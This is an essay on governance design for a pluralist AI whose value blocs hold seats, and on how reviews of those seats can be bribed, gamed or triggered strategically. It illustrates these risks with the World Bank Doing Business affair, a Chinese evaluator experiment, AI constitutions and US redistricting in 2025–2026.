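Smaller bribes also lose most of their value. If honest reviewers are equally likely to vote either way, bribing one known member of a seven-person panel raises A's chance of winning by about 16 percentage points, which is worth 16 units to A and costs 10. Bribing one member of the pool is worth only 1.6 units, because that person has a one-in-ten chance of being on the panel.

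A could get around the price by promising to pay only the people who are drawn. If 36 members of the pool accepted, an average of 3.6 would sit, and A would owe about 36 units. But A would have to approach all 36, and any of them might report it. If each person has a 5% chance of reporting A, it escapes detection 81% of the time when it approaches four people and only 16% when it approaches 36. Much of the pool's protection therefore comes from the risk of exposure. That risk disappears if A is known for giving good jobs to sympathetic reviewers, because A then doesn't need to approach anyone.

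The draw also has to stay secret, or the panel has to decide quickly and without outside contact. Otherwise A can wait to learn the seven names and pay 40 after all. A pool of 70 AI reviewers would offer little protection if they were copies of one model, because an argument or hidden instruction that swayed one would probably sway the rest.

### The Doing Business affair

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how their taxes, regulations and other conditions affected companies. Governments coveted high rankings to help attract investment, according to ClickOnDetroit's *IMF chief facing data-rigging allegations defends actions* (2021). After staff reported irregularities in the data, the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how they happened. The firm's lawyers reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees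 for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

In 2017 the World Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and China was worried about how the Bank would recalculate members' ownership shares. China had ranked 78th in the previous *Doing Business* report, and its officials had complained since May that the ranking overlooked their reforms. In October the draft of the new report ranked China 85th. Its score had improved, but countries close to it in the ranking had improved more.

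On 16 October a leader of the *Doing Business* team approved the report for printing. The next day, according to Machen and colleagues, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told the team to see what would happen if they added Hong Kong's data to China's. That would have raised China to 70th. On 18 October the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, took charge of the issue and, for political reasons, ruled out using Hong Kong's data. She asked the team to test a method that counted only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores. That would have raised other countries too, so a senior director suggested publishing the real figures with an explanation.

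Instead, a few team leaders worked with Georgieva's adviser Simeon Djankov to find figures they could plausibly question and change without much effect on other countries. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and paying taxes. One change gave China more credit for a law whose effects experts disagreed about. China's score rose by almost a point, and the published report ranked it 78th, the same as the year before.

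Machen and colleagues found further changes in the 2020 edition. The report's team raised Saudi Arabia's score to move it ahead of Jordan on a list of the most improved countries. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters the report measured, and Djankov had publicly predicted that this advice would improve Saudi Arabia's results.

The people the lawyers criticised disputed much of this account. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), denied pressuring anyone or offering anything in return for funding (International Business Times, *IMF Chief Says She Did Not Pressure Anyone*). She said in a statement that she had blocked the Hong Kong proposal and that the manipulation came from Kim's office (NDTV, *IMF Chief Accuses Former World Bank President's Office Of Manipulation*). She also told the IMF's board that WilmerHale had mischaracterised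 her actions and that she had understood she was not a subject of its investigation (Reuters).

Kim told the investigators that his aides might have mistaken his wish to know China's ranking for an instruction to improve it. The investigators found no proof that he had ordered any improper change. Djankov denied having a role in revising the 2018 report and said he didn't remember an email in which he praised the changes. The investigators didn't believe him, because emails and building-access records contradicted his account. They cautioned against concluding that Chinese officials had acted improperly. China's foreign ministry called for a comprehensive investigation, according to MarketBeat's *World Bank cancels business report after investigation* (2021).

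The IMF's board kept Georgieva in her post. Shalal and Lawder reported in *IMF board backs Georgieva after review of data-rigging claims* that the board found the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role. The US Treasury agreed that there was no basis for replacing her without more direct evidence, but said the investigation had raised legitimate concerns. The World Bank (2021) ended the *Doing Business* report.

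The Bank's own earlier reviews had already found the data irregular, so the dispute is mainly about who was responsible. According to the investigators, nobody took a bribe. The team knew the correct result, and its leaders said so, but employees feared for their jobs. Some were on short-term contracts and could have lost the right to live in the United States. A review body would be in a similar position if it had to ask A to renew its funding while a draft cut A from 50 seats to 43.

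An auditor who checked each of the three figures separately might have accepted them all, because each change had some justification. The order of events was stronger evidence of manipulation, since the team leaders knew which result their superiors wanted before they looked for figures to change. A review body could make such manipulation easier to detect by recording every change made after it calculates the draft weights. Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, outside audits, publishing the underlying data, and keeping the rankings within the team until they were final.

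### Hiding who will judge

*Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment in China that tested a different protection. The researchers worked with two provincial governments that employed 3,785 college graduates on two-year contracts in rural townships. Each graduate reported to two supervisors, and a good assessment could help them win a permanent post.

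For each graduate, the researchers chose one supervisor at random as the evaluator, whose assessment alone would count. At the start of the evaluation period, they told two-thirds of the graduates who their evaluator was. They told the rest only at the end. They didn't tell the supervisors in either group. About nine months later they collected assessments from both supervisors, and from colleagues whose opinions had no effect on promotion.

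When the graduates knew who the evaluator was, being chosen raised a supervisor's score, relative to the other supervisor's, by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.24 standard deviations. When the graduates didn't know, the researchers found no significant difference. Hiding the evaluator also improved the graduates' work by most measures:

| Measure | Effect of hiding the evaluator |
|---|---|
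| Colleagues' score (1–7) | +0.22 |
| Other supervisor's score (1–7) | +0.22 |
| Evaluator's score (1–7) | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Monthly pay, all graduates | +49 yuan (2.3%) |
| Monthly pay, nurses | +116 yuan (about six night shifts) |

The rise in colleagues' scores was about as large as the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. The figure for nurses is less certain because it is based on only 193 people. About a quarter of the graduates left the study, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs, but the share was similar in both groups.

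De Janvry and colleagues' explanation is that when the evaluator is secret, a favour to one supervisor has a 50% chance of being wasted, while work that both supervisors value is useful either way. Much of the effort to please the evaluator was real work, such as giving priority to that person's tasks, and the researchers had only suggestive evidence of flattery and personal favours. Colleagues noticed some of this effort. When the graduates knew who the evaluator was, 57% of their colleagues' guesses about which supervisor would be more positive were for the evaluator, according to VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022).

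The experiment was about employees seeking a promotion, so it applies to blocs seeking seats only by analogy. It still supports the idea behind the reviewer pool. If A doesn't know who will judge it, it does best to produce evidence that would persuade almost any reviewer, which is also what the founders would want. A could still target whatever the reviewers have in common. If all 70 came from one profession, A could fund that profession's conferences and research.

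### Who can amend AI constitutions today

Today's AI developers have much more control over their systems' values than a review body of this kind would. Some publish what Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, calls AI constitutions, which set out the principles a model should follow. Anthropic has Claude's Constitution, and OpenAI has its Model Spec. Frazier writes that the companies draft these documents behind closed doors and enforce them without outside oversight, and he warns that biased or political actors could capture them.

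These documents don't divide seats among value systems, so amending one is only loosely comparable to reweighting. But the companies hold the equivalent of all four powers over reweighting, from reopening the text to deciding when to train a model on the new version.

Abiri (2026) argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that publishing a constitution doesn't make its authors accountable to the people it affects. Public consultation gives people little power if the company can ignore the result. Abiri cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which a sample of Americans chose principles for a chatbot, and their principles overlapped with Anthropic's by only about half. The 79-page constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Abiri notes, doesn't mention the experiment.

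McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, expect governments to try to regulate AI constitutions for three reasons. Changing the text can affect everything a future model learns, an official can edit plain English without technical help, and a politician can show the change to voters. They argue that the US Constitution's protection of free speech would block many direct attempts to dictate a company's values. But the US government could probably require companies to publish their constitutions, and it could refuse to buy models whose constitutions it disliked.

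A large customer can apply pressure without any formal right to amend an AI's constitution. Abiri describes a dispute in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Claude's Constitution didn't govern the military's models, so the dispute was over a contract. Anthropic held to its terms, but a company that depended more on one customer might have found that harder.

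### Citizens' assemblies

One alternative is to let ordinary people chosen by lot decide. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Audrey Tang, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and governments. Landemore argues that rivals will slow down together only if each can trust that the others are doing so, and that evaluators whom the companies engage, and who judge by the companies' own standards, can't provide that trust. Similarly, B and C would have little reason to trust reviewers A had hired, even honest ones, and might keep spending money to defend themselves.

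Selection by lot prevents a party from appointing its friends, and members who return to their ordinary jobs have less reason to please a future employer. But people without specialist knowledge depend heavily on whoever briefs them. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years and select three AI constitutions. Members would first train for three months on materials compiled by experts from government and industry.

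Buying 51 members of such a council at 10 units each would cost 510 units, far more than a prize of 100. Influencing the training materials would probably be much cheaper, since they reach all 100 members at once. Other people would also write the constitutions the council chooses among, so they would control its options. It would be safer to let each bloc submit its own briefing, print the other blocs' replies beside it, and let members call their own witnesses.

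AI companies may also influence the design of the assembly that would judge them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises how much attention researchers give to random selection and deliberation, and notes that these ideas have inspired AI companies to fund research on AI and democracy. Time is another obstacle. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours holding meetings in as many countries as possible before a global assembly, but doubts there are enough years left.

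A citizens' assembly might be better suited to supervising the reviewers than to setting weights. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance on what officials may do and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Ordinary people may struggle to estimate how much credence a moral theory deserves, but they can understand that someone changed three figures after seeing an unwelcome result.

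### Separate fact-finders and published reasons

Dividing the work can also limit capture. One group would establish the facts, such as each bloc's size and forecasting accuracy, without knowing how its findings would change the weights. A second group would then set the weights from those findings. In the Doing Business affair, the people who changed the data could see exactly how each change would affect China's ranking. Fact-finders who worked from anonymised files, without knowing the formula or the draft weights, would find it harder to aim for a particular result.

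This separation doesn't stop a fact-finder from suppressing evidence, and the second group can't consider evidence it never sees. The founders could have two teams investigate independently. If both are likely to find the proof that A has too many seats, A has to buy both teams' silence, because either one could report it. Two teams cost more than one, and the second won't help if both depend on A for the same records.

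Reviewers could also publish their reasons, so that B and C could look for errors and compare the decision with earlier ones. This would have helped only partly in the Doing Business affair, because the team could have given a plausible reason for each of the three changes. The review body would also need to publish the draft results and the record of later changes, at least once the decision was final.

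Publishing how each reviewer voted would be riskier, because A could then check whether the reviewers it had bribed or threatened had voted as it wanted. The panel could instead keep the votes secret and publish a joint explanation with unsigned dissents, though the public would then know less about each reviewer's conduct.

### Whether an insulated body answers to anybody

Secret ballots, anonymous reviewers and guaranteed funding make a review body harder to influence, but also harder to correct. Reviewers who are safe from A's threats may be equally safe from justified complaints, and they have moral views of their own. If they undervalue C's theory because they find it strange, C loses seats even though no one has captured the reviewers.

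The investigation by Machen and colleagues includes an example of this problem. In the 2020 edition of *Doing Business*, Djankov had the team withhold credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan because he suspected its government of influencing the people who supplied the data, although the team had checked and confirmed most of the country's reforms. He also brought forward a change in method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The investigators found no sign that the Bank's president or board was involved. Djankov maintained his decisions made the report more accurate, but admitted he might have been wrong to introduce the new method without first informing member countries. Staff believed he had broken the Bank's rules, but none could produce a written rule against what he had done.

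Reviewers therefore need to be bound by rules as well as independent of the parties. The founders could require them to follow a published method, apply changes in method only to later reviews, and explain any departure. A bloc could appeal for a breach of these rules, but not simply because it had lost seats. A separate panel chosen by lot could hear the appeal and order a new review by different people, but not set the weights itself.

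Dismissal is harder to arrange, because anyone who can remove a reviewer can also threaten one. If A could dismiss reviewers on its own, they would hesitate to reduce its weight. One safeguard would be to require the agreement of a bloc that gained from the disputed decision. For example, after a review that moved five seats from A to C, A could remove a reviewer only if C agreed that the reviewer had behaved improperly. C might protect a reviewer who had favoured it, so serious cases would still need an outside judge, and the blocs would have a reason to fight over the choice of judge.

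## Who may open a review, and how reviews displace decisions

Even an honest review body can do harm if parties can open reviews too often, because each review takes time away from the decisions the AI exists to make. Newberry and Ord could set aside the question of when to hold "moral elections", but the founders of a real pluralist AI would have to decide who may open a review.

### Who could hold the trigger

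If any party can call a review, each will do so when its chances look best. Suppose C's true support stays at 20%, but surveys put it anywhere between 17% and 23%. C would call a review after a high reading and A would call one after a low reading, so the weights would swing between the extremes.

A majority trigger would stop a small bloc from calling reviews on its own, but it would also protect the largest bloc, A. B and C together hold only 50 of the 100 seats, so they can't open a review without A's support. A needs only one partner, so it could join with B to open a review that takes seats from C.

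The review body may have a budget to defend, even though it has no seats to win. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990), argue that central authorities tend to intervene too often, partly because intervening is their job. Reviewers paid per review would have an obvious reason to find grounds for another, while reviewers on a fixed salary might prefer not to find any.

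The AI may have the best information about how its decisions are turning out, but it decides by the present weights. If it treats opening a review as one more decision, A's 50 seats carry their usual weight, and the AI will seldom open a review that A expects to lose. The founders could have a separate monitoring program open reviews instead, but then whoever wrote its instructions would control when reviews happen.

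An outside event, such as a court ruling or a 10% change in a bloc's membership, could also open a review automatically. This works only if no party can cause the event or decide whether it has happened. With the membership trigger, C could recruit members until it reached the threshold, and A could dispute the count. A calendar date is much harder to manipulate.

### When calling a review pays

Suppose A can spend 5 units to call a review that has a 20% chance of winning it seats worth 50. Its expected winnings are 10 units, for a net gain of 5. If A loses, it keeps all its seats and can make the same call next session with the same expected gain. A will need five attempts on average, spending 25 units, and has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten.

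This assumes the reviewers judge each claim afresh. If each failure made the next claim less likely to succeed, A would stop once the chance of success fell below 10%. A rule against repeating a claim without new evidence would have a similar effect, provided the reviewers could tell new evidence from old evidence presented in a new report.

B can do the same to A. If each can try to take seats worth 50 from the other, their average results per session are as follows, with A's first:

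| | B calls a review | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A calls a review | −5, −5 | 5, −10 |
| A does not | −10, 5 | 0, 0 |

Each side does better by calling a review, whatever the other does, but both lose if both call one. These figures leave out the resources used to defend against a claim, so the actual losses are larger.

A can also profit by only threatening to call a review. Suppose B would have to spend 12 units on its defence and would still face a 20% risk of losing seats worth 50. B would lose 22 units on average from a review, while A expects to gain only 5. Any payment from B to A between 5 and 22 units would leave both better off than a review. If they met in the middle, B would pay 13.5 units, which is 8.5 more than A expects to gain from a review.

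A party can gain by threatening a review it is certain to lose. If B's defence were certain to succeed, B would still give up as much as 12 units to avoid mounting it, as long as it believed that A would go ahead. A would lose 5 units by going ahead, but it might accept that loss once to make later threats believable. Because B may concede before any review takes place, a low number of reviews is weak evidence that the trigger is harmless.

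Instead of paying A money, B could vote for A's choice on a hospital budget that it would otherwise oppose. The AI would then make a worse decision about hospitals because of a dispute over seats. The concession wouldn't settle the dispute, since A could make the same threat next session and C could make one of its own.

### Influence activities

Economists who study firms use the term "influence activities" for efforts to sway a decision-maker. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) explains that employees waste valuable time on these activities because those who can't easily change jobs can gain or lose a great deal from a manager's decision. Milgrom concludes that an efficient organisation limits managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to particular employees but little to the organisation as a whole.

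Many small changes in weight fit that description. Moving two seats from A to C matters to both blocs but may hardly affect the quality of the AI's decisions, whereas correcting an error of 20 seats could matter to everyone the AI serves. Milgrom's argument for barring reviews is therefore stronger for minor adjustments than for major ones.

Milgrom and Roberts explain why a decision-maker that keeps its discretion has difficulty committing to ignore attempts at influence. A manager might promise to promote whoever does the most productive work. When the time comes, the work is already done, and the manager will want to promote whoever looks best qualified for the new post. Employees foresee this and spend time polishing their credentials at the expense of their current jobs. A review body could likewise promise not to reopen the weights for four years, but if A produced impressive evidence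 in the second year, the reviewers would want to consider it. Expecting this, A would start preparing the evidence in the first year.

Milgrom and Roberts give the example of Tenneco, an American conglomerate that bought the Houston Oil and Minerals Corporation in 1980. Tenneco intended to run Houston as an independent subsidiary, but within a year it had lost 34% of Houston's managers and 25% of its exploration staff. Houston paid its key people large bonuses, and a Tenneco executive said the company had to apply the same pay standard to everyone. Milgrom and Roberts think the most likely explanation is a mixture of mistaken judgement and internal politics, made possible by Tenneco's authority to intervene. A single takeover can't prove the theory, but it illustrates why a power can do harm even when its holder doesn't intend to use it.

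Milgrom and Roberts identify three ways that attempts to influence decisions harm organisations. People spend time on them, decision-makers act on distorted information, and organisations adopt rules that would be inefficient if nobody were trying to influence anyone. Japanese firms, for instance, relied heavily on seniority for promotions, which left employees with little to gain from politics, but seniority doesn't always pick the best candidate. Governments have similar problems. Milgrom and Roberts quote former US Secretary of State George Shultz, who called Washington "a seething debating society in which the debate never stops".

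Limiting discretion over reviews can therefore be better than allowing it, even if reviewers would use it perfectly. In the basic contest model, three equal blocs competing for seats worth 100 units spend a total of 66.7 units. If a flawless review would improve the AI's decisions by 40 units, opening it would still leave the blocs 26.7 units worse off in total than keeping the old weights.

*Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) models a legislature that decides how much discretion to give an agency that an interest group will lobby. More uncertainty about future conditions favours more discretion, because a fixed policy is more likely to turn out badly. But if the agency is friendlier to the industry than the legislature is, the legislature should give it less discretion as the legislature's aims move further from the industry's. Founders who expect moral opinion to change greatly, and who trust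 the reviewers, therefore have more reason to leave the trigger for reviews open.

Designers could also restrict how parties communicate with the reviewers. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) explores this approach as an alternative to restricting discretion. A review body might send every bloc the same written questions and refuse all other submissions, but it would then miss anything important that it hadn't thought to ask about.

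### Voting to build a record

Reviews can also distort decisions that have nothing to do with weights. If reviewers treat a party's past votes as evidence, the party has a reason to vote for whatever will look good at the next review.

Suppose C prefers one flood-defence plan to another by 10 units, but thinks that supporting the other plan will impress the reviewers. Under proportional chances voting, switching its 20 votes lowers its preferred plan's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, an expected loss of 2 units. If C expects to gain 0.3 of a seat by switching, and a seat is worth 10 units to it, the expected gain of 3 units exceeds the loss, so C votes for the plan it thinks is worse.

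A would need a larger reward to do the same, because it would lose 5 units by switching its 50 votes. Small blocs are more tempted, since their votes affect the result less. Under majority voting, the temptation can be even stronger. When A and B agree, C can't change the outcome, so it loses nothing by voting with only the record in mind.

What the parties do for the record depends on what the reviewers reward:

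- If reviewers reward votes that turn out well, parties will avoid risky options, even good ones. Milgrom and Roberts describe the same problem among managers, who may turn down risky but profitable investments because a failure would harm their careers.
- If reviewers treat frequent defeats as a sign that a bloc has too few seats, C could propose motions that are certain to fail.
- If reviewers reward compromise, a party could start from an extreme position so that it has something to concede.

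The review body could ignore votes and rely on forecasts that the parties submit under seal. That would remove the incentive but also discard useful information, because a party's votes sometimes show that it understands the problems better than its rivals do.

No experiment seems to have tested this on parties sharing an AI. The closest evidence is the Chinese experiment in which employees who knew who would evaluate them prioritized that person's tasks.

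### Signs that reviews are displacing decisions

Founders could look for displacement in the AI's records. The simplest measure is the share of sessions that the parties spend on weights. If that share rose from 3 in 50 to 15 in 50, the parties would have lost about a quarter of the time they used to spend on everything else.

Repeated filings are a second sign, particularly if few succeed. Ten claims a year might mean the weights are badly wrong. But if claims triple while the success rate drops from 60% to 10%, parties are probably filing to pressure other parties or in the hope of a lucky result.

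Parties that expect to have more seats after a review may also postpone decisions until then. If so, the number of decisions would fall before each review and surge afterwards. The founders could also compare votes shortly before a review with votes on similar questions at other times. A bloc that becomes more moderate every time a review approaches may be voting to improve the record that the review will examine.

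Threats to open a review are the hardest to detect, because a successful threat leaves no review to count. One clue would be that a party withdraws a claim just before a rival changes its vote on something else. All these measures would become less reliable once the parties knew about them, because the parties could, for instance, move their arguments about weights into private meetings.

### US redistricting in 2025–2026

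The fight over US congressional districts shows what can happen when parties start to use a trigger they had rarely used before. States normally redraw their districts after the census every ten years. Federal law doesn't stop them from redrawing more often, but between 1970 and 2025 only two states did so for partisan advantage.

Republicans won the House of Representatives by only 220 seats to 215 in 2024. In 2025 President Donald Trump urged Republican-led states to redraw their districts before the November 2026 midterm elections. Texas went first, and others followed or retaliated:

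| State and date of new map | Who opened the process | Intended gain | What happened to the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, August 2025 | Governor | 5 Republican | In use |
| Missouri, September 2025 | Governor | 1 Republican | Blocked, then rejected by voters |
| North Carolina, October 2025 | Legislative leaders | 1 Republican | In use |
| Ohio, October 2025 | State constitution | 2 Republican | In use |
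| California, November 2025 | Legislature, then voters | 5 Democratic | In use |
| Utah, November 2025 | State court | 1 Democratic | In use |
| Virginia, April 2026 | Legislature, then voters | 4 Democratic | Struck down |
| Florida, May 2026 | Governor | 4 Republican | In use |
| Tennessee, May 2026 | Governor | 1 Republican | In use |
| Louisiana, May 2026 | US Supreme Court ruling | 1 Republican | In use |
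| Alabama, June 2026 | Governor | 1 Republican | In use |

In Texas, the governor could call a special session, and his party had the votes to pass a map. Democratic legislators left the state so the House would have too few members present to act. The session ended without a map, but the governor called another and signed the map in August. Opponents of the walkout also asked the courts to remove the Democrats from office, but the state's supreme court refused in May 2026 (Kupfer, 2026, *Texas Supreme Court rejects attempt to expel Democrats for blocking gerrymander*).

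California and Virginia had commissions draw their districts, so Democrats there had to ask voters to amend the state constitution. California's voters agreed by 64% to 36%. Virginia's amendment included a trigger that let the legislature redraw the map if any other state did so first. Voters narrowly approved it, but the state's supreme court struck it down 4–3 in May 2026. The constitution required an election between the legislature's two votes on an amendment, and the first vote came after early voting in that election had begun.

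Missouri's supreme court ruled 4–3 that a duty to redraw districts after a census doesn't forbid redrawing them at other times. Opponents collected more than 300,000 signatures to force a referendum, and voters rejected the new map. By then, Missouri had held its primary elections under the new map, and it held the general election under the old one. The ruling shows founders that a rule requiring reviews on certain dates may not prevent others in between.

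Redistricting sped up in April 2026, when the US Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* weakened the Voting Rights Act's protection for districts where racial minorities form a majority. Within about five weeks, Florida, Tennessee, Louisiana and Alabama had adopted or revived Republican maps. Louisiana suspended a primary after sending out some ballots, which clearly shows how a fight over districts can delay other business.

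Indiana's Senate rejected a new electoral map in December 2025, with 21 Republicans joining all 10 Democrats. Several of those Republicans later lost primaries to challengers Trump had endorsed. In Georgia, the governor called a special session on redistricting, but state House leaders declined to redraw the maps, according to CBS News Atlanta's *Georgia state House lawmakers will not redraw voting districts during special session*. Requiring several people to agree before a review can start makes abuse harder, but it gives a determined party a reason to replace those who refuse.

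### Who gained from the new maps

Judgements about who had won the redistricting fight changed repeatedly. In June 2026, the Associated Press reported that Republicans had won (ABC News, *Republicans won the redistricting battle*, 2026). By October, Republicans privately worried that they would gain only one seat nationwide (Nichols, *Republicans see shrinking boost from redistricting*, 2026).

Democrats then won the House easily. Republicans had targeted 15 Democratic seats in seven states with their new maps (Wolf, 2026, *How the midterms will determine the next phase of the redistricting wars*). Democrats were set to keep most of them (ABC News, 2026, *After mid-decade redistricting backfires for Republicans, Democrats split on redrawing congressional maps*). In Texas, Republicans gained one redrawn seat near Dallas but lost two of their own in the south of the state (Stanton, 2026, *Four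 States May Redraw Their Congressional Maps After Midterm Blue Tsunami*).

The new maps may still have helped Republicans. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, put the Democratic total at 257 seats or more, but estimated that Republicans had won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. That comparison is a better test of whether redrawing helped Republicans than the number of targeted seats that changed hands, because a party can lose seats overall but fewer than it would have under the old maps.

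By early December 2026 the fight had slowed but not ended. In *What Democrats' Sweeping Midterm Wins Could Mean for the Redistricting Battle*, Lee (2026) quoted a political scientist who thought Republicans might now be more reluctant to redraw maps between censuses. The governors of New Jersey and Pennsylvania said they had no plans to do so. But Maryland's voters had just made it legally easier to draw a new map, and Wisconsin's incoming Democratic leaders were seriously considering one. Stanton listed New York and Mississippi as other states that might redraw theirs.

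Hakeem Jeffries, whom House Democrats had chosen as the next Speaker, promised a bill to ban redrawing between censuses. He added that Democrats would not "unilaterally disarm" if Republicans continued, according to ABC News. The two parties are in the same position as A and B in the earlier table. Each may prefer a ban to a continuing fight, but neither wants to stop alone.

### Where the analogy fails

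Redrawing district lines changes how a state's votes convert into House seats for each party, but not how many seats the state has. For a pluralist AI, the closest equivalent would be to change the voting rule and leave the weights at 50, 30 and 20.

This difference matters because a new map can backfire. Suppose a party has 70%, 55% and 40% of the vote in three equal districts, so it wins two. It could move voters between districts to get 55% in each and win all three. If its support then fell by six points everywhere, it would have 49% in each and win none, whereas under the old map it would have kept one. American commentators call such a map a dummymander.

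An extra seat in a pluralist AI carries no comparable risk. A's 51st seat doesn't weaken its other 50, though it might provoke A's rivals. Fear of a backfire made some American politicians cautious after the 2026 elections, but that fear would restrain blocs much less.

In another respect, redistricting makes open triggers look worse than they need to be, because in most of these states the party that opened the process also drew the map. If A could open a review but independent reviewers set the weights, A's chance of winning would depend more on its evidence. However, California and Virginia had separated those powers, and their governing parties asked voters to recombine them.

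### The case for open triggers

The strongest reason to let any party call a review is that a wronged minority may have no other way to be heard. Suppose C deserves 25 seats but holds 20. If a seat is worth 0.2 units per contested decision, C loses influence worth 1 unit in each one, or 500 units over 500 decisions. Requiring a majority to call a review wouldn't help, because A benefits from the error and can block any majority.

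Redistricting is another example. Utah's voters passed a law against partisan maps in 2018, but the legislature later adopted a map that split Salt Lake County, the state's most populous, among all four districts. Campaigners sued, and a court replaced the map with one that kept most of the county together. Without a way to challenge maps between censuses, the legislature's map would have stayed in use until the 2030s.

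In 2023, a court imposed a map in Alabama that gave Black voters a second district where they had a realistic chance of electing their preferred candidate. In 2026, the state used the same freedom to change maps between censuses to undo that gain. An open trigger helps whoever can win the next review, even when another party has the better claim.

One solution would be to separate complaints from bids for more influence. Any party could call a review by alleging a specific breach of the rules, such as a false membership count, while general arguments for more seats would have to wait. The Utah case was a complaint, because the court could compare the map with a written law. But this would not help a new constituency the founders never considered, since leaving it out would not have broken a rule.

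The founders could also discourage weak claims with a deposit. Suppose calling a review costs 5 units. A has a 20% chance of gaining 50 units, and C has a 60% chance of recovering seats worth 15, so a review earns A 5 units on average and C 4. An extra fee of 6 units would deter both. If each instead had to leave a deposit of 7 units, which the review body returned only to successful claimants, A would lose 0.6 units on average and C would still gain 1.2.

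A deposit would also weaken A's threats, since A would expect to lose by carrying them out. But a rich bloc might pay it anyway to frighten its rivals, and a poor one might be unable to afford it even with a good claim. The review body could set deposits in proportion to each party's seats, although a bloc might then file through a smaller ally.

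## Fixed review dates and automatic formulas

A deposit discourages weak claims, but each party still chooses when to make one. The founders can remove that choice by holding reviews only on dates they set in advance. C can then no longer wait for a survey that overstates its support, nor can A wait for one that understates C's support. The survey on the day may still be wrong, but it is as likely to favour A as C. Fixed dates also end the kind of threat that earned A 13.5 units from B, because A can no longer call a review.

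The contest on the day remains. Every bloc knows when it will take place and can spend years preparing for it.

### How long to wait between reviews

Suppose the AI makes five contested decisions a year. At 0.2 units per seat per decision, ten seats are worth 10 units a year to whoever holds them. At each review, three equal blocs compete for the seats and together spend two-thirds of what the seats will be worth until the next review. They value each future year at 10% less than the year before.

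With a review every year, the prize is 10 units and the blocs spend 6.67 a year. With a review every ten years, the prize is

10 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) = 65.1

and the blocs spend 43.4 all at once. But ten yearly payments of 6.67, discounted in the same way, are also worth 43.4. In the basic model, longer intervals therefore don't reduce the cost of fighting. They save only the fixed cost of each review, such as the reviewers' pay and the surveys and audits.

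The model leaves out the harm that outdated weights do. Suppose each review has a fixed cost of 25 units, the correct weights drift by one seat a year, and each misplaced seat makes the AI's decisions worse by 0.5 units a year. Ignoring discounting, the average yearly costs are as follows:

| Years between reviews | Fixed cost | Outdated weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
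| 10 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 4.75 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 4.75 | 6 |

The blocs' own spending adds the same 6.67 to every row. The best interval here is √(2F / c) years, where F is the fixed cost of a review and c is the yearly harm from one misplaced seat. If c were 2 units instead of 0.5, the best interval would be five years instead of ten. Nobody knows either number for a pluralist AI, so the formula mainly shows what the founders would need to estimate.

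Long intervals between reviews also free the parties' staff for other work. A bloc that faces a review every year needs permanent staff to gather evidence and look after its voting record, whereas one that faces a review every ten years needs them for only a small part of that time.

On the other hand, lobbying will concentrate before the fixed date, and the reviewers will face much more pressure. In the earlier bribery example, A could bribe four of the seven reviewers for 40 units. A would lose by paying this for ten seats that last one year and yield 10 units, but would profit if the seats lasted ten years and were worth 65.1 units. The founders could stagger the seats by reviewing two every second year and fixing each pair for ten years. Each review would then decide seats worth only 13 units, but the founders would have to pay for five reviews a decade.

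Distance also makes it harder to know who will gain, which helps when the parties are choosing rules. Suppose a proposed rule would move ten seats between A and B for ten years. If it takes effect now and A knows it will gain, A has 65.1 units at stake. If it takes effect in ten years, and A sees a 60% chance of gaining the seats and a 40% chance of losing as many, its stake is only

(0.6 − 0.4) × 65.1 × 0.9¹⁰ = 4.5

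A would have much less reason to fight over the second version. The founders could therefore let the parties amend the review rules, but delay every amendment until after the next review.

### The deadlock of the 1920s

A fixed review date doesn't guarantee change. The US Constitution requires a census every ten years, and the 1920 census took place on time. But redistributing seats in the House of Representatives also needed an act of Congress, and Congress passed none for the rest of the decade.

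*Conflict over Congressional Reapportionment* (Napolio and Jenkins, 2023) describes how this happened. Congress had usually avoided taking seats from any state by enlarging the House, which grew from 105 members after the first census to 435. By 1920 the chamber was so crowded that members had given up their individual desks for long tables, and two former Speakers wanted a smaller House. If the House stayed at 435, eleven states would lose at least one seat. The 1920 census was also the first to show that most Americans lived in urban areas. Many rural members feared the growing power of the cities, and some members said the count was inaccurate.

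In January 1921 the House voted 276–83 to amend a bill so that it would have 435 members instead of 483. In October it voted 172–168 to send a bill for 460 members back to committee. Plans to redistribute 435 seats then stalled in 1926, 1927 and 1928. Napolio and Jenkins think that most members probably wanted some kind of reapportionment, but that no particular plan could beat the status quo. Meanwhile, about 15% of the House's recorded votes had margins smaller than the number of seats that should have moved, so some of them might have gone the other way, although we can't tell which.

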